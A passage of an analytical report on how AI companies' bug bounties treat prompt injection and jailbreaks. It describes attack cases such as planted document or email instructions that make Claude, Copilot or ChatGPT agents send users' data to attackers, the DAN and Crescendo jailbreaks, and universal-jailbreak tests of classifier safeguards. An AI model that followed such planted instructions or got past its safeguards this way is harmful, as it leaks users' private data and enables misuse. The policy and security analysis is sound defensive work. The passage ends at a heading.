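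Aim Security warned that any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted input might be open to similar attacks. Aim sells AI security products, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But researchers did find a closely related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could browse the web and read a user's Gmail inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes how an email with invisible instructions made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's computer and the employer's monitoring software might record no trace of it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

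### What a click changes

Microsoft grades prompt injection partly by what the victim has to do. A flaw is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction from the user. It is Important if the user has to click something. In the consumer Copilot program, the top listed reward for manipulating a model's response is $8,000 for a Critical flaw and $4,000 for an Important one.

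Requiring a click makes an attack less reliable because some people will not fall for it. A "zero-click" attack can still require the user to act. In EchoLeak, the employee typed a question and waited for the answer, which takes more effort than clicking a link, but the attacker did not have to persuade the employee to do anything unusual. Reddy and Gujral assume only that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally.

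Several Copilot flaws fall on either side of this line. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that predates EchoLeak. Three other flaws came later. The Cloud Security Alliance covered Reprompt, Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) covers SearchLeak, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers CoSnitch.

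| Flaw | Product | What the victim had to do | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email attack found in February 2024 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link in Copilot's answer | Fixed it in July 2024 |
| EchoLeak (2025) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | Scored it 9.3 and fixed it in May 2025 |
| Reprompt (2026) | Consumer Copilot | Click a link | Patched it |
| SearchLeak (2026) | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Click a link | Scored it 6.5 and patched it |
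| CoSnitch (2026) | Copilot | Open a malicious link | Patched it on its servers |

Microsoft fixed all five, so it treated a flaw as a real security problem even when the attack needed a click. Its bounty rules exclude attacks that require "extensive or unlikely user actions", but opening one link presumably does not count as either.

Reports disagree about how Microsoft rated SearchLeak, which could expose a victim's emails, security codes and confidential files. Expert Insights reported a score of 6.5 (medium) and said Microsoft cited the need for a click as a reason for it. It attributed the word "critical" to Varonis, the company that found the flaw. CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain* reported that Microsoft had classed the flaw as critical. Both could be right, because Microsoft gives some flaws a severity label as well as a numerical score. A critical label would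 depart from Microsoft's own table, which calls one-click data theft Important, but this is possible because Microsoft describes the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

Some user interactions are hard to classify. In May 2026, Willison (2026) noted a Microsoft case in which an agent sent the user a message containing external images, which could leak data when the user opened the message. Opening a message is an action, but most people would open one from their own assistant without suspicion. If the click rule is meant to measure how likely an attack is to succeed, this case is closer to EchoLeak than to a suspicious link.

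Microsoft also rates similar losses differently in the table. A flaw that lets an attacker query a model and recover another user's confidential prompts is Important, even though the victim does nothing. An injection that steals the victim's data without a click is Critical. The rating for recovered prompts depends on how confidential the text is, not on whether the victim has to click. Microsoft does not explain the difference.

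### The dispute over Claude's file uploads

Claude can write and run code in a sandbox, and by October 2025 Anthropic had let that code make requests over the internet. By default, the code could contact only a short list of approved domains, which Anthropic described as sites for installing software packages. The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the list also included Anthropic's API, which lets other programs use Claude.

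*Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the consequences. An attacker plants instructions in a document. When a user asks Claude to summarize it, Claude saves the user's latest conversation to a file and uploads it to Anthropic with the attacker's access key, which puts the file in the attacker's Anthropic account. Each file can be up to 30 megabytes, and the attacker can upload several. The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time before he found a version it would follow.

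Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as "explicitly out of scope," saying it considered this a model safety issue. On October 30, Rehberger updated his post to say that Anthropic had confirmed that such data exfiltration vulnerabilities are in scope and had attributed the closure to a "process hiccup." Anthropic's public program did not yet pay bounties.

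The first ruling had some basis in the exclusions for adversarial testing and content issues that Anthropic applied at the time, since a document containing planted instructions is an adversarial prompt. Anthropic's documentation had also warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties. It advised users to watch Claude while using the feature and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. A reviewer could have concluded that users accepted this known risk when they left network access on.

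Rehberger replied that the default network setting was itself a security vulnerability. "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries," he wrote. He also pointed out that users might reasonably assume a setting limited to package sites was secure. He proposed that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This would have stopped the uploads he demonstrated even if Claude still followed the planted instructions.

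Rehberger has the better argument. As in EchoLeak, an outsider wrote the text, an assistant read it with the user's access, and the user's private data went to the outsider. The main difference is that the user in Rehberger's attack chose to give Claude the document, whereas Copilot found the email by itself. That choice should matter little, because summarizing documents that other people wrote is one of the most common uses of an assistant. The warning in the documentation is also a weak defense, because the upload happens inside a sandbox while the user waits for a summary, and the user would have to recognize it as theft in time to stop it.

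The reason for the reviewer's mistake is less clear. Anthropic blamed its process, but its policy would have made the mistake easy. A reviewer would find an exclusion that fitted the cause of the problem (the model followed bad instructions), but probably not if they started from the effect, a stolen file. The reversal also supports reading the exclusion in Anthropic's 2026 policy narrowly, so that data theft can qualify even if it begins with a prompt.

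The victim test can establish that a flaw is a vulnerability, but it doesn't determine when the company must fix it. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that attackers could use the route Rehberger had reported to steal files through Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday work that Anthropic had released as a research preview two days earlier. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed it. Under the current bounty rules, a report about Cowork at that time would also have counted as non-core, because the product was less than a month old.

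### The dispute over Copilot's boundaries

In January 2026, the security news site BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft had rejected four vulnerabilities that John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, said he had found in Copilot. According to a summary by the security vendor TecnetOne, Russell had used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal Copilot's system prompt, and he had run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses. He had also found that he could get around Copilot's limits on file types by converting a forbidden file to plain text, uploading the text and rebuilding the original inside the session.

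Microsoft said it had assessed the reports under its published criteria and found them out of scope, according to a statement translated into Japanese in Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026). It said a report can be out of scope because the finding crosses no security boundary, affects only the finder's own environment, or reveals low-privilege information that does not count as a vulnerability. Microsoft did not specify which reason applied to which report.

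Russell answered that Claude refuses inputs that Copilot accepts. In his view, this shows that Copilot lacks a check that a competitor has, so Microsoft cannot blame the limits of language models. This is a good reply to the claim that the behavior is unavoidable, which some commentators made about prompt injection and which Mynavi News took to be Microsoft's position. But in the statement Mynavi News quotes, Microsoft says that the flaws do not cross a boundary, not that they are impossible to fix. Claude's refusals do not show that the flaws cross a boundary, because a bug can be easy to fix and still harm nobody.

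The file-type bypass is the most interesting of Russell's reports because he defeated an actual restriction in Copilot. Whether this creates a victim depends on what the restriction protects. If Microsoft uses it to keep dangerous files off its servers, getting one past the check defeats a layer of defense, but the file still has to do something outside the session before anyone else is affected. Running commands raises the same issue, since the sandbox, the isolated environment where they run, is meant to contain them. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reports that researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs later went further, using a Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

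Microsoft treats some prompt injections as vulnerabilities. It patched Reprompt the same month, after researchers showed that a link could make Copilot leak a victim's personal data. Based on the published accounts, Russell's reports did not show a similar way to expose another person's data, and Microsoft's ruling follows from its rules. His indirect injection used text the user had not typed, but it exposed the system prompt, and Microsoft does not treat that as a vulnerability.

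According to Mynavi News, some researchers took a position between the two sides. They saw Russell's findings as symptoms of poor input validation, which they accepted was a vulnerability, but they thought it was wrong to demand a fix for each example. Bounty programs have a similar rule for ordinary flaws. Anthropic, for instance, pays one bounty when several vulnerabilities share an underlying cause.

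A stronger objection to Microsoft's approach is that serious attacks often consist of steps that look harmless separately. In EchoLeak, getting an email past the classifier would not have hurt anyone if Copilot had no way to send data out, and the overlooked link format was harmless without planted instructions to exploit it. CPO Magazine made the same point about SearchLeak, whose three component flaws were not especially worrying until Varonis combined them. Under the victim test, whoever completes the chain gets the reward. Someone who finds only one part may have the report rejected, and then has little reason to report the next one.

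Despite this drawback, companies have a practical reason to make researchers demonstrate a victim. Almost any odd behavior could become part of a future attack, and reviewers cannot investigate every possibility themselves. Microsoft softens the rule a little by offering public acknowledgment for reports that lead to a fix but earn no bounty. It would be reasonable to also pay a small amount for bypassing a named defense, such as the classifier for planted instructions, even without a complete attack.

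### When only the answer changes

Microsoft's severity table includes attacks that influence what an assistant tells someone else without taking any data. After the entries for stealing data and performing privileged actions, it lists attacks that let someone "influence or manipulate the generated output". But the same table defines prompt injection as causing unintended output that results in "a specific security impact". It does not define when a changed answer is a security impact rather than just a bad answer.

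This already happens outside research demonstrations. Microsoft has described numerous attempts at what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. The attacker creates a link that, when clicked, opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt can include an instruction to remember a recommendation, which may then affect the assistant's later answers. Microsoft observed attempts against multiple assistants and called an assistant manipulated in this way "compromised".

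These attacks have a victim, since the person who gets the biased advice did not write the instruction. They are structured like the web attack in which a link fills in a vulnerable field. But no file leaves the user's account, and the attacker might gain only a sale. Google's 2025 program offers one way to classify these attacks, because it rewards those that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. A false recommendation stored in an assistant's memory seems to fit that description, while a single biased answer does not.

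Bounty programs have good reason to be cautious about reports that outside content changed a single answer, because an assistant that summarizes a web page is supposed to be influenced by its contents. If the page praises a product, the summary may well repeat the praise. A bounty that covered every such influence would attract many reports about advertising and flattering reviews, and reviewers would have to decide how much influence was too much. They can check much more easily whether a private file reached a stranger's server.

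Still, a wrong answer can do more damage than a stolen email, and it can also lead to theft. Reddy and Gujral mention an early attack in which hidden text on a web page made Bing's chatbot try to phish its users, or trick them into giving away private information. The chatbot only produces text in such an attack, but the attacker may end up with someone's password. The attack is probably best classified by its outcome, as data theft that requires some user interaction.

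Other effects are harder to classify. TecnetOne describes a Word document with a hidden instruction that made Copilot behave erratically and crash. Someone other than the user can write such a document, so the attack can have a victim. But the report would probably still earn nothing, because the user loses only a working session and Microsoft's bounty rules exclude denial-of-service attacks, which make a product unavailable.

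Google's 2023 rule about tools whose responses are used to make decisions avoided part of this problem. It is better than excluding all changes to output because it distinguishes a silly summary from a manipulated approval. But reviewers must know what a tool's output is used for, which is easier with a specialized product than with a general chatbot.

### Victims outside the product

Microsoft's exclusion refers to "users other than the attacker", which leaves out people who do not use Copilot. This usually doesn't affect whether a report qualifies. If an attacker steals an employee's inbox, the employee's clients lose their privacy too, but the report qualifies because the employee is a user.

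The victim is harder to identify when a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV. The recruiter uses the model and receives bad advice, but the other applicants may miss out on the job without using the product. Google's 2023 wording covers decisions that directly affect "victim users", so the recruiter would have to be the victim unless Google interpreted "users" broadly. In Microsoft's table, the closest match is an attack that influences output. The report might also fail if the recruiter's company had built the screening tool itself, because the Copilot bounty excludes vulnerabilities in applications that users create.

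The victim can also be the organization that sets the rules for its own employees. In early 2026, Copilot summarized emails that companies had labeled confidential, despite policies meant to keep it from using them. Microsoft told Fox News that the problem "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The summaries drew on messages that users had written themselves, so in that sense nobody had crossed a boundary. But the policies were a security control, and they had failed. Microsoft agreed that Copilot should not have behaved this way and changed its configuration for business customers worldwide.

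This was a malfunction without an attacker, and Microsoft's statement was not a bounty ruling. But the case shows that the result depends on whose permissions reviewers consider. Copilot revealed nothing new to the employee, but it processed text that the employer had told it not to process.

The largest group of people outside the product are those an attacker might harm with a chatbot's help. If someone persuades a model to give instructions for a weapon, the attacker is the only user involved, and the possible victims are strangers. A test that counts only other users as victims excludes a report of this jailbreak. If the test counts everybody, a company that wants to reject jailbreaks on principle needs a reason other than the absence of a victim.

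## Jailbreaks in the user's own session: asking whether the flaw can be fixed

In June 2024, Microsoft published a demonstration of a user getting ChatGPT to explain how to build a Molotov cocktail. The user used Crescendo, a technique that moves a conversation toward the forbidden subject over several turns. Only the user saw the instructions. When Google reviewed the first year of its AI rewards, it singled out jailbreaks among the out-of-scope problems that researchers kept finding.

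A jailbreak in the user's own session fails the victim test because it harms no other user. Companies also give a separate reason for excluding jailbreaks, the fixability argument. They say that bounties suit only distinct flaws that engineers can repair one at a time, and that jailbreaks are not flaws of that kind.

### What the rules say

Four of the five companies exclude jailbreaks, though their wording varies. Under most of their rules, a report can still be in scope if it shows more than the jailbreak itself.

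| Program | What it excludes | What could bring a report back into scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | "Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses (e.g. DAN and related prompts)" | A further, directly verifiable security impact on a service in scope |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Jailbreaks, and general content-policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact" | A direct path to user harm, together with discrete steps that would fix it |
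| Google, 2023 criteria | Prohibited, misleading or false content that people generate "in your own session" | A clear security or abuse issue |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Content issues, and injections that affect only the attacker | A security impact on another user |
| Anthropic, bug bounty | "jailbreaks, harmful content generation, and hallucinations" | No exception stated |
| Meta, general bounty | No mention of jailbreaks | A security or privacy risk in a Meta service |

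DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a well-known prompt that tells a chatbot to play a character with no restrictions. OpenAI's security rules also exclude getting the model to explain "how to do bad things" or to write malicious code.

In late 2024, Microsoft excluded injections that produced content "shown only to the attacker". It now excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone else. The new wording therefore also covers injections that show offensive text to a second user. This probably made little difference in practice, because Microsoft already had a separate exclusion for offensive chat responses.

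Meta does not say whether it pays for jailbreaks. Its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) mentions several impactful reports on its generative AI tools but does not describe them. Meta would presumably reject a jailbreak report under its general warning that many software bugs are not security issues. It rejects most reports of any kind, and paid for nearly 600 of the nearly 10,000 it received in 2024.

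### The reasons OpenAI and Google give

OpenAI made the fixability argument first. OpenAI (2023) announced a bounty of $200 to $20,000 for "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" without mentioning jailbreaks. The detailed rules on Bugcrowd excluded them from the start, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) quoted the exclusion on launch day. In those rules, OpenAI explains that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that they often need substantial research. It asks people to report them through a separate form so its researchers can use the reports to improve the model.

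Google gave three reasons in its one-year review:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess.
- Reviewers struggle to tell which jailbreaks are duplicates, so they cannot easily decide who reported one first.
- A model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and "fully mitigating them may be completely infeasible".

In the same post that makes the point about the user's session, Google acknowledges that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". It also planned grants for jailbreak research to help it find objective ways to classify impact and recognize duplicates, two problems it had raised as objections.

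By October 2025, Google no longer thought a reward program was "the right format" for content issues, according to a statement that SecurityWeek quoted, because the program exists to bring in security and abuse reports and reward them promptly. Kotsovinos and Flynn also wrote that content problems need long-term training across the whole model. But a slow repair does not necessarily rule out a prompt reward, because a company can pay once it has confirmed a flaw. Some security flaws are also slow to repair, and Microsoft needed months to fix EchoLeak.

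Google's first-year figures don't settle the matter, because Google does not explain why about five in six reports led to no change. Some may have been jailbreaks that it rejected, and others may have been wrong or impossible to reproduce. Google's 2025 totals imply that it paid about $12 million across all its programs in 2024, so the roughly $50,000 it spent on AI reports was less than half a percent of a typical year's rewards.

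Google's low total spending on AI reports helps explain why it worried about the supply of jailbreaks. If it had paid even $500 for each working jailbreak, 100 of them would have doubled that total.

### Why an endless supply is not enough

Bug bounties already pay for kinds of flaws that keep recurring. Developers have known how to prevent cross-site scripting for many years, yet they still write pages that allow it. Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays as much for these flaws as for manipulating a model's response. Nobody expects the payments to end cross-site scripting, so the fact that jailbreaks will keep appearing is a poor reason to exclude them from bounties.

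The companies have a good answer to this: each scripting flaw has its own patch. The flaw is at a particular place in the code, where a page displays someone's text without first making it harmless. Once a developer fixes it, every malicious script fails there, including ones nobody has written yet, and an attacker has to find another flaw.

A jailbreak usually has no such location. Microsoft reported that it had dealt with the Molotov cocktail conversation in its safety filters, but that models were still susceptible to the technique and people regularly discovered variations. An attacker may get past the filter by changing the wording or the subject, whereas a correct software patch still works if the attacker rewrites the script. Both kinds of flaw can be repaired, but the repair for a jailbreak covers fewer variations of the attack.

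It also makes flaws hard to count. If a program counts them by their underlying cause, as Anthropic does, most jailbreaks of a model might count as one flaw, and only the first reporter would be paid. If the program counts prompts instead, a researcher could reword one successful jailbreak a hundred times and ask for a hundred payments.

Counting techniques rather than prompts would be a reasonable compromise. Microsoft describes jailbreaks as a group of methods. DAN adds instructions to a single message, Crescendo works over several turns, and other attacks insert strings of characters that are meaningless to people. Reviewers could plausibly treat these as three findings, however many prompts they received.

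Google already had a similar rule in the program where it first put its AI criteria. It rewards a technique for manipulating Google Maps ratings with a large volume of fake reviews that its systems fail to detect, but not a report that merely points out a business whose ratings look fake. Fake reviews, like jailbreaks, are in endless supply, and Google dealt with that by paying for the method.

This would not remove the duplicate problem. Two researchers may describe their techniques differently and still exploit the same gap in a model's training, and staff may only discover this after retraining the model. Ordinary programs have rules for overlapping reports. Google's panel can give one reward for several related abuse reports. Microsoft's 2024 rules allowed an extra payment for a duplicate that contained new information, and Meta may pay for a later report showing that an earlier flaw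 is still there or is worse than it thought. These rules work because reviewers need them only occasionally. With jailbreaks, reviewers might need them for most reports, and many researchers would dispute the decisions.

A program can also reduce the supply of eligible jailbreaks by limiting the subjects it accepts. 0DIN, a bounty program that covers models from many companies, sets these limits for each model. It does not accept jailbreaks about illicit substances for Cohere's Command R, and for IBM's Granite it also excludes copyright violations. This is some evidence that a bounty can set workable limits on jailbreaks, but 0DIN does not maintain these models, so its rules are little evidence of whether anyone can fix the jailbreaks. Some of the five companies have gone further and pay for jailbreaks in closed programs.

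Some of the policies that Piao and colleagues studied accept jailbreaks, so the wider industry does not agree that they are unsuitable. A larger share accept harmful output, which is odd because a jailbreak is a common way to get it. This may be because companies are more willing to accept a report about a bad answer than to invite people to look for ways around their safeguards.

### Paying for flaws that nobody can eliminate

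Prompt injection is the clearest problem for the fixability argument. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anything will ever eliminate it. Microsoft took a similar view of jailbreaks in 2024, when it told developers to assume that any generative model could be susceptible and to limit the damage. It also classed indirect prompt injection as one of two basic families of jailbreak, alongside the "classic" kind, in which users try to extend their own powers over the system.

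Yet Microsoft pays for indirect injections that harm another user, and OpenAI pays for third-party text that reliably hijacks an agent. OpenAI requires researchers to identify a discrete fix only for flaws outside its listed categories, so it does not require one for a hijacked agent. If bounties were suitable only for problems that engineers can eliminate, both companies would have to stop paying for injections.

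A defender of the argument could reply that the repair can be made in the software around the model, as EchoLeak showed. A jailbreak offers fewer opportunities for such a repair, because the attacker wants the harmful text itself and a chatbot's purpose is to show text to the user. The company can add a filter that checks answers, but the filter has to recognize a dangerous answer in whatever form the user requests.

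This reply explains why a report about injection is often more useful to engineers than one about a jailbreak. It does not show that fixability should be the dividing line, because a reviewer would still have to look at what the attacker achieved. Microsoft pays nothing for an injection that changes only the attacker's own conversation, even if a small software change would prevent it.

Conventional rules also exclude some flaws that look easy to fix, because their consequences are minor. Microsoft typically pays nothing for a bug that lets a malicious website log someone out. Meta excludes scripts that run only on certain isolated domains, where they presumably cannot reach a user's account.

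By contrast, Google's abuse program offers rewards for reporting risks that come with useful features. For example, an app that lets people find friends by importing their contacts becomes a risk if a spammer can look up unlimited numbers of people. Google can limit the lookups, but spammers can still use the feature within the limit. Rewards range from $100 to $13,337, depending on the probability and impact of an attack, and Google accepts protections that reduce a problem without ending it. Google had excluded jailbreaks from this program even though it designed the program partly for problems without a complete fix.

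Consequences explain these decisions better than whether the flaw can be fixed. Microsoft argued in 2024 that a jailbreak's severity should depend entirely on what happens as a result. Harmful content returned to a single user is "an isolated incident that, while harmful, is limited". An incident is more severe if the system takes automated actions or shows the content to other people. That principle fits Microsoft's treatment of injections, and it allows a company to reject a report of a rude answer without claiming that the answer was impossible to prevent.

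A jailbreak in the user's own session can still affect other people, which weakens the argument that its impact is limited. Microsoft's own list of jailbreak risks includes "actionable instructions for dangerous or criminal activity", which a user can use to harm people outside the conversation. How much the chatbot contributes to that harm depends partly on what the user could have found without it.

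### Answers already available elsewhere

Google and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks that only produce information already available elsewhere. Google's 2023 rule excluding harm already possible with "other tools" also covers an answer to a harmful question when "the answer is already available online". OpenAI's safety bounty gives a similar example, a jailbreak that returns information "easily findable via search engines". Microsoft also considers how available the information is when it decides whether to investigate a content issue.

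Excluding information that is easy to find elsewhere is sensible, because a chatbot adds little danger by repeating firebomb instructions that a person could find in a few minutes. The exclusion doesn't depend on whether the flaw can be fixed, since a company could easily block a particular answer and still decide that a report about it wasn't worth paying for. But this reasoning applies only to information, because the availability of racist abuse online doesn't excuse a chatbot for producing it.

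The companies set different limits. For example, a model might collect facts from twenty technical papers and turn them into a procedure that an amateur can follow. Each fact is already online, so a reviewer who read Google's wording broadly could reject the report. Under OpenAI's wording, the procedure might not count as easily findable. Microsoft's table covers this case most directly, because it includes content that significantly reduces the effort or expertise needed for harmful activities, particularly when the model "reveals or synthesizes" material that is not widely available. Microsoft's version is the best of the three, since combining scattered information is one of the main uses of chatbots.

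If Google's phrase "other tools" includes competitors' chatbots, Google could more easily reject a jailbreak that works on several companies' models than one that works only on Gemini. Researchers would then earn less for reporting the more widespread weakness.

A researcher can show that the model gave an answer, but it is much harder to show that a determined person could not have found the same answer elsewhere. Reviewers also need enough expertise to tell whether the instructions would work, since the model may have invented them, and they must avoid encouraging researchers to collect dangerous material as evidence. Reviewers don't face these problems when they check whether an email reached another account.

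It is unclear how OpenAI treats a jailbreak that yields information not easily found elsewhere. The company puts jailbreaks out of scope but gives easily found information as an example of a bypass without demonstrable impact, which could suggest that a jailbreak with more serious results deserves consideration. Such a report would not fit any listed category, however, so under the case-by-case rule it would have to show both a direct path to user harm and discrete steps to fix the problem. A researcher who extracted rare weapons information could therefore still be denied a reward for lack of a fix, although a researcher who hijacked an agent would not have to suggest one.

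## Universal jailbreaks that closed programs pay for

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties but pay for some in closed programs. Since July 2026, OpenAI has offered $50,000 for a technique that defeats its fixed test on biological risks, and Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. In both programs, the company chooses in advance which model researchers attack, which harm counts and what an attack must achieve.

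### Why the technique has to be universal

Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Michael Sellitto, its head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that many earlier bounties had excluded jailbreaks. He also said it was widely recognized that all deployed models were "jailbreakable to some extent", so the company would have learned little from one more example. Axios reported that Anthropic would accept only repeatable flaws that consistently produced a variety of harmful outputs. A flaw that made a model reveal credit card details once, but that nobody could reproduce, would not qualify.

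Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why Anthropic cares most about universal jailbreaks. They worry about a person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. That person needs detailed help with many separate steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works on one question but fails on the next is of limited use.

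Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a many-step process to show why they consider a universal jailbreak much more dangerous than a partial one. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent or equally difficult, and they present the model only as an illustration.

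### What a classifier safeguard does

Anthropic's programs mainly test classifiers, which are separate models that check a conversation and block prohibited material. In the version that Sharma and colleagues describe, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

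Anthropic trains these classifiers using a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many acceptable and unacceptable conversations, which become the training data. If a new threat appears, staff can revise the list and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude.

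### What the first tests found

Anthropic's August 2024 program offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak. According to *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the program gave participants access to safeguards the company had not yet released, whereas an earlier invitation-only bounty had covered its public models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

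Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Anthropic had models without safeguards answer the same questions and turned those answers into a rubric for each question. A language model scored the answers participants obtained, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of a model without safeguards.

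None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six, even with all their reports combined.

Anthropic still paid $95,000, because it scaled rewards to the number of questions answered. Almost $3,000 of this went to participants who filled in surveys about their working hours. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the group spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). At the central estimate, the jailbreak rewards come to roughly $20 an hour.

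The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which makes the result less impressive, since a classifier that refused everything would also have no universal jailbreaks. But the participants probably achieved less than their scores suggest. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, earning points with answers much less useful than an unguarded model's.

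An ordinary software bug caused what appeared to be a universal jailbreak in one report. After the classifier flagged an answer, the system could still send the user up to 128 more tokens of it. The report came in through a jailbreak bounty. A company that closes jailbreak reports unread would miss bugs like this one, which an engineer could fix.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic opened a similar test to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of attempts. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two winners each used several jailbreaks.

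Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It also paid the two other winners, bringing the total to $55,000, and published the winners' names.

The public challenge produced a universal jailbreak in a week, while the closed program produced none in two months. This does not prove that open testing works better. The public challenge had fewer questions on a narrower subject, and Anthropic had presumably replaced the prototype with its later version, which increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Participants could check their answers with an automatic grader, which someone trying to make a weapon would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could have responded to repeated attacks.

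Anthropic has since replaced that system. Its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first check that uses little computing power and reads Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing text. Suspicious conversations go to a more powerful classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. The new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use. It increased computing by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the older system.

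Testers made 198,000 attempts on the new system over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. According to the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. These results all come from Anthropic's own staff, who credit HackerOne with substantial support for the human testing and thank outside testers, including the British and American government AI institutes.

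### Anthropic's continuing program

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was testing protections for AI Safety Level 3, a standard in its policy for models that might help people build weapons of mass destruction. The program ended on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats.

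Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) has no closing date and pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Anthropic gives accepted researchers a fixed set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers. It uses an internal rubric to set the payment based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and it has sole discretion over what counts as substantial harmful information.

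The scope has narrowed as the reward has grown. The 2024 announcement mentioned cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 program dropped cybersecurity, and the 2026 program concentrates on biology. The target has also changed from safeguards not yet in use to those protecting a live product.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI started later, with a model that was already in use. Its *Agent bio bug bounty*, announced on July 17, 2025, asked researchers for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. It might also pay smaller amounts for partial success.

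OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (September 2025) kept these prizes and the ten questions, but the jailbreak also had to work "without prompting moderation". This probably means that researchers had to get the answers without setting off OpenAI's monitoring. The requirement makes the test more realistic, since OpenAI could investigate a user whose requests kept triggering its checks.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the test to five questions and limited it to GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, the desktop application for OpenAI's coding agent. The program no longer listed a set prize for using several prompts. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. After July 27, only GPT-5.6 was in scope. OpenAI said it would continue the program with its later frontier models and tell participants about changes in scope.

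| Date | Company | What researchers attack | Test | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten questions on weapons of mass destruction | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, open to the public | Classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Universal jailbreak on weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 |
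| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Ten biological and chemical questions, one prompt | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | The same, without prompting moderation | $25,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Classifiers on its most advanced live model | Fixed set of biological questions | $35,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five biological questions, one prompt | $25,000, later $50,000 |
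| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Fixed biosafety test | $50,000 |

### How the rules answer the objections to jailbreak bounties

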